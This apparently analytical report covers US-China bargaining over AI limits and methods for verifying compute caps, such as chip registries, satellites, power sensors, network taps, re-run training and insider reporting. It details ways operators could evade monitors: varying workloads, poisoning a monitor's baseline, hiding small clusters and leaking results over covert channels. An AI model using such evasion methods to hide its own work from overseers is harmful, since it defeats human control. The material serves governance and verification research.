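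For example, two states are dividing benefits worth 100. The leader could claim 55 today, but it expects to be able to claim 80 in a few years, after a race that would cost each side 10. It will therefore accept nothing below 70 now. The follower expects the race to leave it with 20 minus the same cost of 10, so it should accept anything above 10. Any division that gives the leader between 70 and 90 would leave both better off than racing. But people in the weaker country, who can see only the present balance of 55 to 45, would regard all of these deals as surrender.

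The follower's government might also dispute the forecast. If it thought the leader's claim would peak at 60, it would expect to keep 40, minus its costs of 10, and would demand at least 30. Since the leader would accept no less than 70, the only possible division would be 70 to 30, and a slightly more optimistic follower would refuse it. Each government would also have a reason to exaggerate its future power to get better terms. Disagreement about how fast AI will improve is therefore an obstacle to a deal even when both governments want one.

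A leading state that had taken the payment could still break its promise once it was stronger. Pimpale compares it to a traveller stranded in a desert without cash, who can get a lift home only if the driver trusts him to pay on arrival. To get the lift, he would gladly hand over his driving licence as security. A leading state that wanted a treaty could likewise deposit something it would lose by cheating. Pimpale suggests recent missile designs or the weights of an AI model.

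The deposit would quickly lose its value if the leader cheated. After a year of secret research at five times the ordinary pace, the deposited model would be five years of ordinary progress out of date. Missile designs would help the follower only after it had built the missiles. The leader would have to renew the deposit regularly, and the two sides would have to find a holder they both trusted. Spy agencies would then try to break into the holder's computers. Releasing the weights might also put a dangerous model in more hands. Collateral could increase the penalty for cheating, but it works best when inspectors catch the cheating early.

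### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The clearest agreement on AI and nuclear weapons dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty, and it did not rule out using AI for early warning or to advise leaders. But both governments put it in writing, and it applied to a specific decision.

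The United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argued that the United States would gain from the talks by learning about China's progress, risks and weaknesses. This gives the country ahead in AI a reason to talk even if it doesn't intend to accept limits.

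A summit in Washington followed in September. It ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced plans beforehand for a line on which each side could report AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry welcomed further talks but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*).

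Bessent said the two sides would take the dialogue forward at the Shenzhen summit in November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up the direct channel for serious incidents. These are useful in a crisis, but none limits how much computing power a country may use, what research it may automate or how many interceptors it may build.

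After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. This agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons, unlike the Lima statement, but is much vaguer. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. An officer who approved a computer's list of targets in 30 seconds would arguably satisfy the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommended.

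Neither Trump nor Xi has moved towards a cap on AI itself. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is close to what Pimpale would expect a leader to say. Washington also has a way to slow China without slowing itself. It recently tightened the rules on Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports that Beijing called this economic coercion. As long as such controls seem to work, the United States has less to gain from a mutual limit. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

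### Keeping the options open

RAND's *Freedom of Action* strategy (2026) would keep American options open instead of committing the country to one course, because the government does not know how fast AI will improve, whether the United States will stay ahead, or whether China would keep a bargain. Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, similarly want to preserve future leaders' choices, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

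An incident line, research on verification and a more secure submarine force are worth pursuing because they would be useful with or without a treaty. Other measures are hard to reverse. Once a state has put thousands of interceptors in orbit, its rival will have started building weapons to get past them, and a later offer to remove the interceptors will not eliminate those weapons.

Waiting to negotiate can also remove one basis for a treaty. While neither the United States nor China knows who will lead, both have a reason to accept limits as insurance against falling behind. If the United States waits until it is confident of winning, it will no longer have that reason, and if China pulls ahead in the meantime, neither will China. A treaty negotiated then would have to rest on fear of a shared disaster or on whatever concessions the country that was behind was willing to make.

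## How limits on AI development could be verified

A government that limited its own AI would want to know that its rival was obeying the same limits. Its inspectors would have to establish where the rival's AI chips are, what they are running, and whether the rival has any undeclared chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a country that cheats will do so wherever inspection is weakest. Perfect monitoring of every known chip would achieve little if the rival could run a secret data centre.

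Inspectors would focus on chips because the other ingredients of AI are harder to monitor. Electricity has many other uses, and algorithms can be stored on a disk. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. The table lists the main ways to check these chips, with a rough judgement of how ready each is.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
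|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from declared sites | Who owns how many chips, and where | Feasible for new chips, hard for old ones |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Little that is secret | Works now above about 10 megawatts |
| On-site inspection | Extra, missing or altered equipment | The layout of the site | Works now |
| Power sensors | Training on chips declared to be doing something else | When and how hard chips are working | Laboratory tests and simulations |
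| Network taps | Data that does not match the declarations | Only fingerprints of the data, if the design works | Designs and early pilots |
| Re-running declared work | False accounts of how a model was trained | Models, data and code, inside a sealed cluster | Early pilots |
| On-chip mechanisms | Nearly any undeclared work on the chip | Everything the chip handles, if its security fails | Not secure enough |
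| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know about | Whatever the staff reveal | Could start soon |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts verification methods partly by whether the inspected state must consent. Satellites can be used without permission, but most methods that show what a chip is doing require access to the building that houses it.

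### Finding the chips

To build a registry, inspectors could record each AI chip as it left the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. For now, nobody could build a secret factory that could make such chips.

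Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a state has registered a million chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors ask to see 3,200 chips chosen at random, they have about a 96 per cent chance of asking for at least one that is missing. They would still have to find out whether a missing chip had been hidden, scrapped or stolen.

Chips already sold are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI has traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings. A complete list of sites would help a rival plan an attack, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told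 each other where their nuclear bases were.

Data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs a large water-based cooling system, which stands out on a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one, although the sample contained only a few small ones.

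Electricity records have the same weakness. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check each one. But between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, and so do many ordinary businesses, which makes the smaller data centres hard to pick out. All these figures assume that owners are not trying to hide their data centres. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips might escape detection.

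### What 1,000 hidden chips could do

An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second at its peak, and large training runs typically achieve something like 40 per cent of that. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would therefore perform

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17

calculations a second. It would complete a training run of 10^24 calculations, the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10^26 would take it about eight years.

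| Hidden H100s | Power | Could satellites find the site? | Time for 10^24 calculations | Time for 10^26 calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very likely | 7 hours | 29 days |

A hidden cluster matters more when the cap on training runs is lower. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban runs above caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. A state with 1,000 hidden chips could break the strictest cap every month, but would need 79 years to break the loosest. The loosest cap is therefore much easier to verify, but it would let every member openly train models with a thousand times as much computing power as the strictest would allow.

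### Checking what the known chips are doing

Inspectors on site can count chips, install cameras that show if the cameras themselves have been tampered with, and compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses such cameras and plan checks at nuclear sites. But inspectors can't tell what a rack of chips is running by looking at it.

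Power use can also reveal AI training. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate, exchange their results and start again together, so the whole site's power use rises and falls with each step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. On simulated data, with a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected 96 per cent or more of the training runs that the operator had not tried to hide. The best way to hide a run was to keep changing the amount of work in each step, which concealed up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small trials, hiding this way also required about two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model.

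A sensor on each chip can detect smaller violations. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a clamp around the power cable to record 17 models on one of Nvidia's H200 chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from the chips themselves, across nine types of chip. In both studies, software learned from examples to recognise training and was right at least 97 per cent of the time. But *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that detection fell to 43 per cent in one study and as low as 48 per cent in the other when the operator mixed training with ordinary use in ways the software had not seen.

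Kimpson tried the reverse approach, recording permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. On one H200, this detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among other work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by responding only when many chips raise alarms at the same time, since a large training run uses thousands of chips.

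The operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work that are used to set the monitor's alarm level. Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of training to half an hour of these recordings made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training. The monitor still raised no alarm on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no sign of the tampering. The models in these tests were tiny, and the operator did not adapt its methods to defeat the monitor.

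Inspectors could physically limit large training runs instead of looking for them. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' requests. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tests a cap on the speed of the connections between chips, which would block large training runs while still letting the chips serve users. A prototype of the cap worked on real AI chips, both when operators obeyed the limit and when they tried to get round it.

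### Taps and re-runs

A network tap copies the data on a cable, and giving inspectors that copy would expose everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving them only a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message but does not reveal its contents. The operator keeps the messages. Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the operator has to send the matching messages to a secure facility that checks them without showing them to anyone. If the operator had falsified one record in 1,000, 3,200 such checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting it.

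The device has not been built, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to make a demonstration version. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, and is meant to stop the operator from getting the results of forbidden work out unnoticed. It would not stop the work itself, and it depends on guards to stop anyone carrying the results out on a disk.

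The secure facility could also re-run part of a declared training run. The operator would save copies of the model at regular points, together with the data and code used between them. Inspectors would choose stretches between saved copies at random, repeat the training from the start of each, and check whether it produced the next saved copy. If 5 per cent of the stretches were false, checking 60 random stretches would expose the fraud 95 per cent of the time. In a run of 1,000 stretches, this would take 6 per cent of the original computing power.

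Two difficulties remain. Repeating a calculation can give slightly different results, so inspectors have to accept approximate matches, and a cheat may be able to produce a false record that is close enough. An operator could also provide an honest record of one training run and leave out another. Baker and colleagues therefore propose adding up the computation used for all the declared work and comparing it with what the site's chips could have done, but this has a margin of error. If inspectors could account for 98 per cent of a site with 100,000 chips, the missing 2 per cent would equal 2,000 chips, twice as many as in the hidden cluster.

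Chips could do some of this checking themselves, by signing a record of each job or running only with a current licence. This would give inspectors the clearest view, because the chip handles the data and code directly. But Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in equivalent features made by itself and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A state would also have to trust that its rival had not built a secret switch into chips it made or licensed.

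### What insiders could reveal

A large AI project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI credited 287 people, not counting Microsoft's staff, with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would report it. If a government used 30 carefully chosen people, the chance would fall to 26 per cent.

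Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, with agreed limits on the questions, so that employees can report a violation without giving away trade secrets. Insiders can also expose attempts to defeat the other methods. For example, a state that hid a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, whose staff could then report it. But this method will weaken as self-improvement approaches, because AI that automates research will reduce the number of people who have to know about the research.

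### How soon could it work?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on what data centres compute today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that algorithms may improve quickly. Verification would require special equipment in the data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where inspectors could examine secret material. Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic, but expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers have done much more work to develop them and try to break them.

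In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for verifying limits on AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, an engineering firm, is already building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing runs a set of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes its findings, including failures. These accounts come from the projects' own developers, and neither project resembles an inspection of a hostile state's data centre.

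MIRI's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) looks for a system that states could add quickly to existing data centres. It combines taps and re-running with physically isolating the site and wiping the machines' memory. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the field of AI verification tiny and short of money, and says that research on verifying AI treaties is essentially nonexistent in mainland China. That could become a serious obstacle, because Beijing is unlikely to accept equipment that its own engineers have not helped to design or test.

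### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Because algorithms keep improving, even a perfectly enforced cap would limit AI less each year. The table shows what the 1,000 hidden chips could do if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, which would increase it a hundredfold in just over four years.

| Training starts | Calculations needed to match today's 10^26 model | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
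| Now | 10^26 | 7.9 years |
| In 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| In 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 11 months |
| In 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3.5 months |
| In 4 years | 1.2 × 10^24 | 5 weeks |

The cluster's owner would get the model soonest by waiting about two years and then training for 11 months, which would take less than three years in total instead of eight. A project that needs 10,000 chips today would probably be visible from space, but in about two years it would need only 1,000 and could be hidden. Better chips would shorten the wait, and so would methods of training over slow connections, which let an owner spread the work across several small buildings.

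To hold AI capability steady, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, and a training run on 16 H100s could exceed that in three weeks. MIRI's draft treaty does not require owners to put a cluster that small in a monitored facility.

A ban on research that makes AI more efficient would slow the decline. If it halved the pace, the hundredfold gain would take more than eight years. But inspectors would have to detect forbidden research as well as forbidden training. Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed limit to hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

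### Why self-improvement is the hard case

Automated AI research includes some training, but much of it consists of an existing model writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results. A power sensor would not distinguish this work from ordinary use of the model. A model may perform nearly the same calculations when it speeds up a customer's software as when it speeds up its owner's training code, and a cap on the connections between chips would allow both.

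Taps and re-running could show that the operator had handed over a true record, but a person or another AI would then have to read the work and decide which programming tasks were AI research. An AI judge could work inside the secure facility and report only whether the operator had passed. It would still have to read the developer's most valuable secrets and apply the treaty's definition of AI research.

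The experiments may also be too small to notice. If each used 10^21 calculations, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's treaty begins monitoring, the hidden cluster could complete one every 42 minutes, or more than 12,000 a year. An operator would struggle to smuggle a whole model past a network tap, but a new training method discovered in these experiments might take only a few pages to describe. A hidden channel that carried one bit a second could send about 1,800 words a day.

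A violator could gain an advantage before anyone had agreed that a violation had happened. A sensor may raise an alarm within seconds, but inspectors then have to rule out innocent explanations. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* gives the examples of a stray cosmic ray that changes one bit and a fault in the checking software. If operators can explain away every alarm, the checks will not deter anyone, but treating every alarm as a deliberate violation would soon wreck the treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown.

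Suppose diplomats argue for six months before inspectors can close a hidden site with 1,000 chips, and the AI there is speeding up its own development to five times the ordinary pace. Algorithms would improve about 16-fold in that time, so the 1,000 chips could do what would have taken 16,000 at the start. After the site closed, the owner would still have the improved algorithms and could run them on any other chips it had.

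### Counting chips and counting missiles

Limits on nuclear weapons were easier to verify than limits on AI development would be. A missile silo takes months to build, stays where it is and has few peaceful uses. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. Excess missiles violated the treaty however they were used, but whether a chip is legal may depend on what its owner runs on it, which can change within hours.

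Nuclear treaties could also tolerate small errors. If Russia had hidden extra warheads equal to 1 per cent of the 1,550 that New START allowed, it would have gained about 15, too few to change the balance. But 1 per cent of a million AI chips is 10,000, enough to complete a run of 10^24 calculations in three days. Under nuclear treaties, governments also had time to argue about violations, as they did for six years over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

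Inspectors could monitor the few plants that make advanced chips much as American inspectors once monitored a Soviet missile plant. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they stood at the gates of the plant, at Votkinsk, and checked what came out. Harack and colleagues note that new methods of missile verification, developed towards the end of the Cold War, helped make that treaty possible. This is a reason to work on ways of verifying limits on AI before governments are ready to negotiate.

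Civilian nuclear power is a closer parallel still, because the same centrifuges can make fuel for a reactor or uranium for a bomb. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares nuclear and AI verification method by method. The IAEA sets its inspection schedule partly by how long a state would need to turn material into a weapon, and aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month. A month would be much less adequate for AI that was rapidly improving itself. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can collect years later, whereas a calculation may leave no trace once the owner has wiped the machine. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of its own inspections.

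A limit on how many AI chips may be switched on would be the AI rule most like a limit on missiles. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power without learning anything about its owner's models or having to determine whether the owner would have used it for research or for customers. The rule would cover self-improvement on every chip the inspectors knew about. But it would prevent the medical, commercial and scientific work those chips could have done, a loss that governments did not face when they gave up missiles.
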